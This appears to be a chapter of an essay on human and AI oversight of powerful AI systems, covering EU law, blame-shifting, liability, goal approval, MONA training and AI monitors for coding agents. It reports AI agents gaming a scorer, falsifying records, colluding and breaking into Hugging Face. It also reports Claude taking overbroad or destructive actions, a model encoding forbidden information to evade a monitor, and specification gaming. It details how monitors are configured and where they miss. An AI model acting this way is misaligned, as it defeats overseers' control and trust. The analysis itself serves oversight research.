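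Article 14 of the EU AI Act also demands more than sign-off. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes it as a standard of capability, since the overseer must really be able to override the system. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot escape the Act's high-risk category by adding a reviewer who is unable to overturn the output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

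Regulators can see that a company appointed an overseer and sent her on a training course, but they will find it hard to check whether she would recognise a bad output. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance, even though they were trained and had the power to disagree with the AI.

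The requirement to interpret the output correctly is especially hard to meet when the output is superhuman. The Act qualifies this by requiring these abilities of overseers only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves open whether a company may use a system that nobody can interpret. The Act also classifies systems by their use, not by the capability gap. Its list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, law enforcement and migration, but not economic planning, so the finance ministry's plan would probably fall outside Article 14.

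#### Two people for a biometric match

The Act does require sign-off in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. The two reviewers can come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

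Two people comparing the same blurred photographs will often make the same mistake, and a second reviewer who knows the first said yes may hardly look, so the word "separately" is important. The rule suits this task because people can at least compare two faces for themselves.

The two-person requirement has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. False matches in these areas can be among the most damaging, because they can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

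#### The delay

None of these duties apply yet. The original deadlines were 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline. Lawmakers explained the delay by saying that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies to assess compliance.

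The rules will apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they take effect only if the design of those systems later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore spend years using a recruitment tool released in early 2027 that doesn't meet Article 14. The Omnibus also weakened a related rule on training. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI, only to support them in learning about it.

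### Blame without control

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers are also making human review their default safeguard for AI in government. Green (2021) examined 41 policies of this kind and found three approaches. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, some required that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

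Green found two flaws in policies that require human review of algorithms. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, partly because agencies often adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it outperforms the staff who are then supposed to correct it. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because a human reviewer gives a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, blame falls on the frontline official instead of the leaders who bought the system or the company that sold it.

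Michigan's MIDAS program supports both sides of this argument. Human review roughly halved the rate of false fraud accusations, but an official's involvement may also have made the many that remained look more trustworthy than they were.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, as the tracing condition also suggests. The rule would be hard to meet for superhuman outputs, because an agency cannot show that its reviewers catch errors that no expert can identify.

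*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the best-known term for the shifting of blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

Her main historical example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full, concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error. The operators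 did make the accident worse, but they acted on false information from a control room that other people had designed.

The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona is a less clear case. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had been streaming a television show, and federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Sitting for hours in a car that nearly always drives itself makes inattention likely. The driver was partly to blame, but she bore nearly all of the criminal responsibility.

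Aviation law deliberately does something similar. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that American pilots are legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it. Flying has still become extremely safe, so making the operator responsible need not stop an industry from improving its machines. But pilots also have long training and the authority to take over, and investigators look for causes beyond the cockpit. Someone who approves superhuman outputs may have the legal responsibility without any of these protections.

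### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

A signature can also fail when the signer could have checked. ProPublica obtained internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, about a system called PxDx that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month, which would have taken her 20 hours at that average speed.

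The Becker's report *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* says many states require an insurer's medical directors to review patient files, but it quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit." Each denial carried a doctor's name without the medical judgement that the name implied.

It is unknown how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica explains that the reversal rate of about 80 percent cited in a congressional committee chair's letter to Cigna was for appeals over a different kind of decision, requests for approval before treatment. The Hospitalist reports that two policyholders brought a class action over the automated denials, accusing Cigna of failing to conduct a thorough, fair and objective review. Cigna has defended the system as a way to verify billing codes.

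Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, these doctors could have checked the files, so putting their names on the denials was not unfair to them. But one doctor could not have reviewed 60,000 files in a month, and the company had built a process that relied on doctors not trying to. Punishing individual doctors would have left that process in place.

The records did let reporters calculate the 1.2 seconds, which would have been impossible if the software had rejected the claims without leaving any trace of a reviewer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches the pattern of many decisions over time. An auditor doing systemic oversight could have spotted the problem from the timestamps, without any medical knowledge.

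### Where governments have drawn the line

Since January 2026, a pilot in Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each renewal. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone, and it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

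Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. That is weak evidence of how it handles renewals, where the danger is often a change since the first prescription, such as a pregnancy or a new drug. The 250 reviews are more relevant, but they cannot rule out rare mistakes. Even if the doctors found no errors, the true error rate in that class could plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. This also assumes that the doctors would notice every error.

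A prescription renewal is not a superhuman output, since any doctor could check it and another doctor has already decided to prescribe the drug. The pilot is more interesting as a legal model, because Utah assigned responsibility in advance by limiting what the system may do, testing it under supervision and making sure an insured company is accountable for it.

Governments have been less willing to give up human involvement in war. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In its account, China said more generally that AI should remain under human control. Two years earlier, the governments had put a narrower commitment in writing when Presidents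 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

An officer could be "involved" by approving each strike, by watching with the power to stop it, or by setting the area and type of target before launch. Scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about which of these is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one view in which a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and another in which proper targeting procedures beforehand can be enough. They accept that control can be less direct than deciding on each attack, but doubt that existing procedures would ensure it. A general would need to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the laws of war in that place, and the enemy's chances of tampering with its software.

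An agreement of this kind would also be hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody watching a strike from outside can tell whether an officer considered it for ten minutes, approved it after one second or played no part. Each side would therefore worry that the other had removed its approvers to act faster.

### Making developers and deployers liable

If signers often cannot prevent the harm, the law could make other people pay for it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, starts from a formula that American courts use to decide whether somebody was careless. A person is negligent if she failed to take a precaution whose burden B was less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

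B < P × L

Htin applies it to a hospital AI that finds tumours from patterns in the pixels that no human can see. The clinician's burden of verifying such a finding is effectively infinite, so she isn't negligent, and the patient may have nobody to sue. He would therefore require deployers, the organisations that use the system, to design the reviewer's job so that a person can do it, and to train staff on how the system fails. Courts would presume developers negligent unless they could show that they had followed a recognised safety standard. He supports this with the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can build in a warning signal once, whereas thousands of hospitals would each have to make up for its absence.

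Other scholars favour strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Htin objects that this could discourage innovation and open-source work. But strict liability is particularly useful for superhuman systems because a court doesn't have to decide what reasonable care would have been. The developer, who knows the most about the system, decides which precautions are worth their cost.

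The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but a revised Product Liability Directive remains. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive lets courts presume that a product was defective or caused the harm when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove.

A promise to pay is worth less to a client who may be unable to prove the failure. In Bauer's analysis, if a client loses v and can prove the failure in only a share θ of cases, the provider must promise at least v/θ to compensate the client fully on average. For a loss of €1 million that clients could prove 40 percent of the time, the promise would have to be €2.5 million. Courts may not enforce a payment so much larger than the loss, and the provider may not have the money. Proof becomes harder when clients check the AI's work with a tool built on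 the same model, since both are likely to miss the same errors.

Defenders of individual sign-off reply that spreading liability makes everyone less careful. Suppose a €20,000 precaution would remove a 1 percent chance of a €10 million loss. It is worthwhile because it prevents €100,000 in losses on average. But if ten companies share the loss equally, each would save only €10,000 on average, so none has a reason to pay for the precaution alone. An employee whose employer covers every loss has even less reason to read carefully.

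This is a good argument against dividing liability into small shares, but a weaker one against moving it away from the signer. A company that bears the whole loss has a strong reason to take the precaution, and it can supervise and dismiss careless staff. The law can also limit a signer's responsibility to what she is able to do. A doctor at Cigna could have read a file, signed a statement that she had read it, and been liable if the statement was false. A clinician using the tumour detector could certify that the scan belonged to the right patient and that the proposed treatment was safe for him, while the developer would be responsible for patterns she could not see. A signature that stated what the signer had checked would assign responsibility to her more fairly than one that said only "approved".

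Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company with €1 billion in assets that risks causing €100 billion of damage can lose at most 1 percent of the damage, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Insurance could fill part of the gap, but Bauer notes that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Compensation is also no use to the victims of an engineered pandemic. In such cases the law has to prevent the harm, and an approver who could not recognise it is a poor safeguard on her own.

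## Approving goals instead of means

An approver who cannot judge an AI system's plan may still know what she wants the plan to achieve. Under goal approval, people sign off on an objective and its limits before the system starts, and the system then chooses and carries out the means without further approval. In Baum and Laux's terms, the approver moves from being in the loop to being over the loop.

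Suppose a large hospital has about 50 bloodstream infections a year from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into a large vein to deliver drugs. The board gives the problem to an AI system that can schedule staff, order supplies and send instructions to the wards. Before it starts, the board approves a mandate with five parts:

| Part of the mandate | What the board approves |
|---|---|
| Objective | Cut infections from 50 a year to 30 |
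| Forbidden methods | Withholding a line, test or drug that a patient needs; turning patients away; changing how the hospital counts infections |
| Budget | £500,000, 2,000 hours of nurses' time and access to ward records |
| Test of success | Infections over the next twelve months, counted by a laboratory that the AI does not control |
| Conditions for stopping | Deaths on any ward pass an agreed level, half the money is gone without improvement, or the medical director orders a halt |

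The AI decides everything else. It could change the disinfectant, remind doctors to remove lines sooner or retrain the night staff, and it could switch from one idea to another without asking. When the year ends or the AI reaches a stopping condition, its permission expires and the board decides whether to renew it.

Good methods for this problem need not be superhuman. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that a short list of precautions, such as washing hands and removing unnecessary catheters, had cut these infections by up to two-thirds in Michigan's intensive care units. But if the AI found a method that no doctor had thought of, the board could benefit from it without understanding the reasoning behind it.

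### Why approve goals?

People usually know more about what they want than about how to get it. A violinist with an injured hand may be unable to choose between two operations, but she knows she cares more about playing again than about the scar. Governments already delegate this way. Since 1997 the British government has set a target for inflation and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target, the Bank's governor must explain why in an open letter. But the Bank has only a few well-known tools, while a superhuman AI may have many more, including some that its approvers have never imagined.

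Approving goals also saves attention. Someone with ten hours a week for approvals could spend one minute on each of 600 actions or two hours on each of five mandates. Users of Claude Code seem to treat large decisions differently from small ones. Anthropic found that they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests.

That is a big difference, but a rejection rate is not a catch rate. It also depends on the false alarm rate and on how many plans are bad, so two very different groups of users could both reject 39 percent:

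| | Share of plans that are bad | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Rejected plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 40% | 90% | 5% | 92% |
| Users who reject at random | 10% | 39% | 39% | 10% |

Anthropic's figures don't show which group real users resemble more. Some users may reject a plan because reading it made them realise they wanted something else, which is useful but is not the same as catching an error. The 3 percent figure is also weak evidence of carelessness, since most permission requests are probably routine.

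A coding plan largely describes means, such as which files the agent will change and in what order. The 39 percent figure therefore gives some support to asking people about fewer, larger decisions, but none to not showing them the means.

### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson has developed the most complete institutional form of goal approval, which he calls futarchy. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders in betting markets would determine which policies were likely to raise it.

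Suppose the legislature scores welfare from 0 to 100, and somebody proposes the finance ministry's ten-year economic plan. Two markets open. In one, traders buy and sell a contract that pays £1 for each point of the welfare score at the end of the decade if the government adopts the plan. The contract in the other market pays at the same rate if the government rejects it. If the prices are £62 and £58, traders expect welfare to be four points higher with the plan, so the plan becomes law. The exchange then cancels every trade in the second market and returns the money.

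Under futarchy, no voter or minister has to understand the plan. An AI system could write it, other AI systems could trade on it, and anyone who spotted a flaw could profit by betting against the plan. Futarchy checks the means more strictly than the hospital's mandate does, because traders assess them before anyone uses them.

However, the prices can mislead because they measure what traders expect to happen if the government adopts the plan, which may differ from what the plan would cause. If traders think the government would adopt a harsh budget only when it privately expects a recession, the contract for adoption will be cheap even if the budget would help. A government could remove this distortion by deciding a few proposals by lottery and cancelling the bets on the rest, but it would probably not choose a ten-year plan at random.

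A market also corrects an error only if some traders can see it. Hanson argues that anyone who tries to manipulate a price gives better-informed traders a chance to profit at his expense. But if one company's AI understood the economy far better than everyone else, no trader would be better informed, and other traders might copy its bets.

Even accurate prices would reflect only what the legislature had put into its measure of welfare. If legislators forgot to include clean rivers, a plan that polluted them could still win.

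### What goals leave out

Specification gaming means achieving a stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described an AI they had trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the AI scored about 20 percent higher on average than human players.

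People game objectives too. After the English health service told emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours, some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside so the clock would not start.

The hospital's AI could do something similar with blood tests. A laboratory confirms a bloodstream infection by growing bacteria from a patient's blood. Suppose doctors now test all 50 patients who have infections, and new guidance from the AI leads them to test only 30. The laboratory would then count 30 infections, so the AI would meet its objective without preventing any, and 20 patients would go undiagnosed. The laboratory's independence doesn't prevent this, because it can find infections only in the samples it receives. The board did forbid withholding tests that patients need, but doctors disagree about which feverish patients need one, and the AI could choose the strictest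 guideline that anyone would defend.

Omissions also affect how the AI spends its budget. Suppose the nurses who look after central lines also turn patients to prevent bedsores, which the mandate does not mention. The AI then has a reason to move an hour of nursing from bedsores to lines even if this prevents only a thousandth of an infection, no matter how many bedsores result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled a situation in which several things people value compete for limited resources and the AI's objective covers only some of them. They worked out when pursuing such an objective indefinitely drives people's overall welfare as low as it can go. One remedy is to let people update the objective as they see the results. A hospital that reviewed the mandate every month would notice the bedsores sooner than one that waited a year.

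### Harm in the means

A complete list of outcomes would still not settle which methods are acceptable. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that its automated classifier blocked inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, it tried to stop programs across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors.
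- When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, it reached for a role with full administrative control.

The public upload would have shared the report, and the administrative role would have given access to the billing data. Someone who approved only the goal, and later checked only whether Claude had achieved it, might not have noticed a problem in either case.

Some methods wrong people even when nothing leaks or breaks. The hospital's AI could cut infections by secretly filming nurses at the sinks or by banning visitors from the wards. How much surveillance nurses must accept is a decision about other people, and Amodei's distinction between governing society and completing a task does not settle it.

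The board could add secret filming and visitor bans to its forbidden methods. But it can ban only methods somebody has thought of, and much of the appeal of a superhuman system is that it finds new ones. Alternatively, the board could list what the AI may do, such as changing supplies, schedules and training, and require sign-off for anything else. This would be safer, but the board would lose some of the AI's best ideas or send them back to an approver who may not understand them. The board would also be approving kinds of means, not only a goal.

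### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while working on an assigned task, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were told to use only one specified vulnerability and that any other approach would fail. They had an objective, a restriction on methods and a test of success. However, the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible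 task.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but the agents found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts to check that they had used the permitted vulnerability, so they thought submitting the flag would not be enough.

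So the agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. They tried to replace the targets with easier ones, falsify records of their own actions and tamper with the grading. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find records that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

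The agents were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never implemented. They treated the restriction on methods as part of the score, so they worked on appearing to comply with it. An approver who reads "use only this vulnerability" in a mandate, however, probably takes it as a limit on what the AI will do.

The incident is poor evidence of how often a released model would break the rules of a hospital's mandate. The task was hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that would normally block much of this activity. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which may explain why they accepted one another's requests so readily. METR had to delegate much of its reading to an AI model that had taken part in the incident, and could not rule out that this model misled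 it. But the main finding, that the agents discussed their written restriction extensively and put enormous effort into getting around it, matters for any mandate.

Nobody could have approved every action of tens of thousands of agents. A person could more easily have handled requests at the edge of the mandate, such as those to enter another organisation's computers. OpenAI would have had to enforce that limit with a technical barrier, since the agents were already disregarding an instruction.

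### Goals within goals

The agents also divided up the work. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big], gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed on parts of them. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that began with an assignment from PHASEONE[big]. Each assignment was a means for the agent that gave it but a goal for the agent that received it, and OpenAI had not approved any of these lower-level goals.

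A goal can also be a means to a broader goal. Cutting infections, for example, is a means to healthier patients, so the board cannot tell from the rule "approve goals, not means" which level to approve. If it approved "make patients healthier", the AI might close the maternity ward and spend the money on vaccinations. Approving "replace the disinfectant on Ward 6 by Friday" would return the board to signing off on single actions.

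A reasonable rule is for the board to approve the broadest goal for which it can still foresee the kinds of things the AI might do. For a cleaning contractor, that goal could be quite broad. If nobody can foresee a system's methods, the board has to approve something closer to individual steps, and it again has hundreds of decisions to make. Approving goals therefore saves the most attention when the system is predictable, and a superhuman system is likely to be less predictable.

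### Did it work?

People must also be able to tell whether the AI achieved the goal, and chance can mislead them even with something as easy to count as infections. If infections occur independently and at a steady rate, a hospital that expects 50 a year has less than a 1 percent chance of seeing them fall by 40 percent or more, to 30 or fewer, by luck. A small hospital that expects five has a better than one in four chance of seeing a fall that large, to three or fewer, so it could easily renew its approval of an AI that had no effect.

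The finance ministry has a harder problem, because judging whether its economic plan succeeded may be as difficult as judging the plan itself. Someone must still decide what counts as success, and the ministry can't compare the results with those of a plan it didn't try. It could use a quicker test, such as growth over the next year, but the AI could pass that test by borrowing heavily and leaving later governments to repay the debt. Specifications exact enough for a computer to check may solve the problem for some software, but nobody has written one that defines a good economy.

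### Failing a task instead of breaking the rules

An AI system also needs to know what to do when it cannot reach the goal within the limits. Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

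Under Microsoft's rule, an ExploitGym agent with an impossible target would have stopped and reported that it could not do the job. Such reports would also have helped OpenAI discover that many of the tasks were broken. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it had no results showing that models would follow it. OpenAI's agents disregarded a clear instruction about methods, which suggests that the behavior that training rewards may matter more than the wording of a rule.

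Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for success, v points for honestly reporting failure and nothing for an honest attempt that fails. A workaround passes as a success with probability s, and otherwise the developer catches it and deducts k points. On an impossible task, the honest report earns more on average if

v > s − (1 − s)k

If 20 percent of workarounds pass and there is no penalty, honest failure must earn more than 0.2 points. But the model would then earn more by giving up whenever it had less than a 20 percent chance of success, so the developer would lose some useful attempts at difficult tasks. A penalty of 0.25 points solves this, because a workaround earns nothing on average and even a tiny reward for honesty is enough. However, if 60 percent of a more capable model's workarounds passed, honest failure would have to earn more than 0.5 points despite the same penalty.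 The developer would then have to choose between a model that gives up easily and one that has a reason to cheat.

Microsoft's rule also doesn't cover unwritten limits. The hospital's AI could reduce blood tests under a defensible guideline and honestly report that it had broken no rule.

### Approving each step

Developers can also change what the AI learns to aim for. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step shortcuts, in which an early action that looks harmless makes a later one succeed. For example, an AI might write an easy exam for itself and then pass it. An overseer who looks at each step separately may see nothing wrong.

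In ordinary reinforcement learning, the AI learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises the immediate reward r plus the rewards it can expect later:

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval, A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Before anyone sees the results of an action, the overseer bases her approval on how useful she expects it to be for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, because she can approve a step that will pay off much later. But training gives it no reason to prefer a step whose benefits she cannot foresee.

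The Google DeepMind researchers tested this on a language model that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The model earned one reward for correct tests and another if its program passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs scored well on those but badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept aside. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured score but wrote better programs. Both versions had the same rewards, but under MONA the reward for passing could not influence how the model wrote the tests.

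In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training stopped mentioning it but learned to encode it in the tone of the rewritten text. It wrote that a Welsh teacher had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", while an English teacher with identical figures had "very little disposable income". The MONA model did not encode nationality, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information.

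These results count against approving goals alone. Much like the hospital's AI, the loan model had an objective, a forbidden method and a monitor to enforce the ban, and rewarding it for results taught it to break the ban undetected. The monitor's penalty did not seem to cause the secrecy, since in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality and it still passed the information on in secret.

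Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on results, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and using the outcome to score the earlier step. The model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned. Approval prevented the shortcut only when it depended on whether the step seemed good beforehand, which is a judgement about means. A prediction market could provide that judgement, as in futarchy, if the AI's reward came from the market's forecast and not from what later happened.

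A hospital could still combine MONA with goal approval, since MONA is a training method and goal approval applies once the AI is in use. An AI trained with MONA would probably favour methods that made sense to its overseers, so leaving the means open would be less risky for the board.

The evidence comes from simple settings. The language model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older and fairly small model, on tasks with only two steps. Longer sequences appeared only in a toy world of blocks on a grid, where an AI with ordinary training learned to block a camera and collect its reward twice. MONA does not prevent shortcuts that take a single step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just returns the expected test answers. The AI also still has an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is, so the overseer faces the same persuasive but flawed proposals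 as any other approver.

The other drawback is reduced capability. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder. They understood that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer would have disapproved of the move, so Farquhar and colleagues think that an AI trained with MONA would find such moves difficult, if not impossible, to learn. It could still surpass people, since an overseer can recognise many good steps that she would not have thought of herself. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on then-current systems, because those systems could do only limited harm, and recommended better monitoring first. Eighteen months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which casts some doubt on that advice.

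Giving up surprising moves makes little sense in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. The finance ministry has no such test, and a brilliant plan and a disastrous one may look equally strange to its economists. Suppose nine in ten of the AI's strange plans would each gain the country 1 unit and the tenth would lose it 20. Adopting them all would lose an average of 1.1 units per plan, so the ministry would do better to accept only plans it could follow. If the tenth plan lost only 5 units, the country would forgo an average gain of 0.4 units for every strange plan the ministry refused.

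## AI monitors in place of human approvers

A written limit does little unless something enforces it while the AI works. OpenAI's agents ignored theirs when they broke into Hugging Face, and no person could have read everything that tens of thousands of agents did. An AI monitor can read all of it without getting tired. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (in auto mode) and OpenAI's Codex (in Auto-review), now let a monitor handle most of the permission requests that once went to the user.

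### How the two systems work

In auto mode, many actions never reach the monitor. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can search files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, because searches change nothing and these edits are easy to undo. The monitor, a classifier, reviews almost everything else before it happens, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

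The classifier has two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. Both stages receive only the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, such as web page text, because they may contain planted instructions. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

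Codex works inside a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the network. Auto-review checks an action only when Codex asks to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a second Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer receives a condensed record that includes the first agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. It therefore has more context than Anthropic's classifier but is less independent of the agent it checks. When Anthropic tried giving its classifier the fuller record, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

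| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | A request to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the monitor receives | The user's messages and the proposed actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| What follows a refusal | The agent looks for a safer route or asks the user | The agent looks for a safer route or asks the user |
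| What ends repeated attempts | Three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back manual approval | Three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn |

A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back through Auto-review, which can refuse again if the policy does not let users overrule refusals of that kind. Most actions therefore don't need a person's approval, and a few can be refused even with it. Anthropic's classifier is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. A user who still wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

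### Ten thousand actions

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

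The user therefore faces 3 interruptions instead of 720. If she used to spend ten seconds on each request, she could now spend 40 minutes on each of the three in the same total time. But she no longer sees the 713 requests that Auto-review approved. She reviews only actions that the monitor already flagged as suspicious, so she cannot catch the ones it missed.

These figures do not show how many of the 713 were dangerous. Suppose 5 of the 720 were, and Auto-review stops 90 percent of dangerous requests. On average, one dangerous action would then get through in every 20,000. A single developer might accept that. At a company whose agents took a million actions a day, about 50 dangerous ones would get through daily, and the company would need backups and other protections that limit the damage.

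### What the test results can show

Real dangerous actions are too rare to measure a catch rate easily, so OpenAI built artificial ones. Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

| Type of danger | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions to hijack the agent | 99.3% |
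| Prompt injection, including attempts to delete or tamper with data | 90.2% |
| A harder set of whole action sequences | 96.1% |

The last figure is based on an easier standard, because refusing any one action in a sequence counts as a catch. OpenAI thinks most of the misses behind the 90.2 percent figure were not serious enough to block, and says its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

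AI monitors may catch invented dangers more easily than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data and 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different dangers. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on such real actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. It could also be higher, because the set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, and so leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

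The first stage alone missed only 6.6 percent of the real overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action. A classifier can't determine whether that tradeoff is worthwhile, because it depends on how much harm people will accept for convenience.

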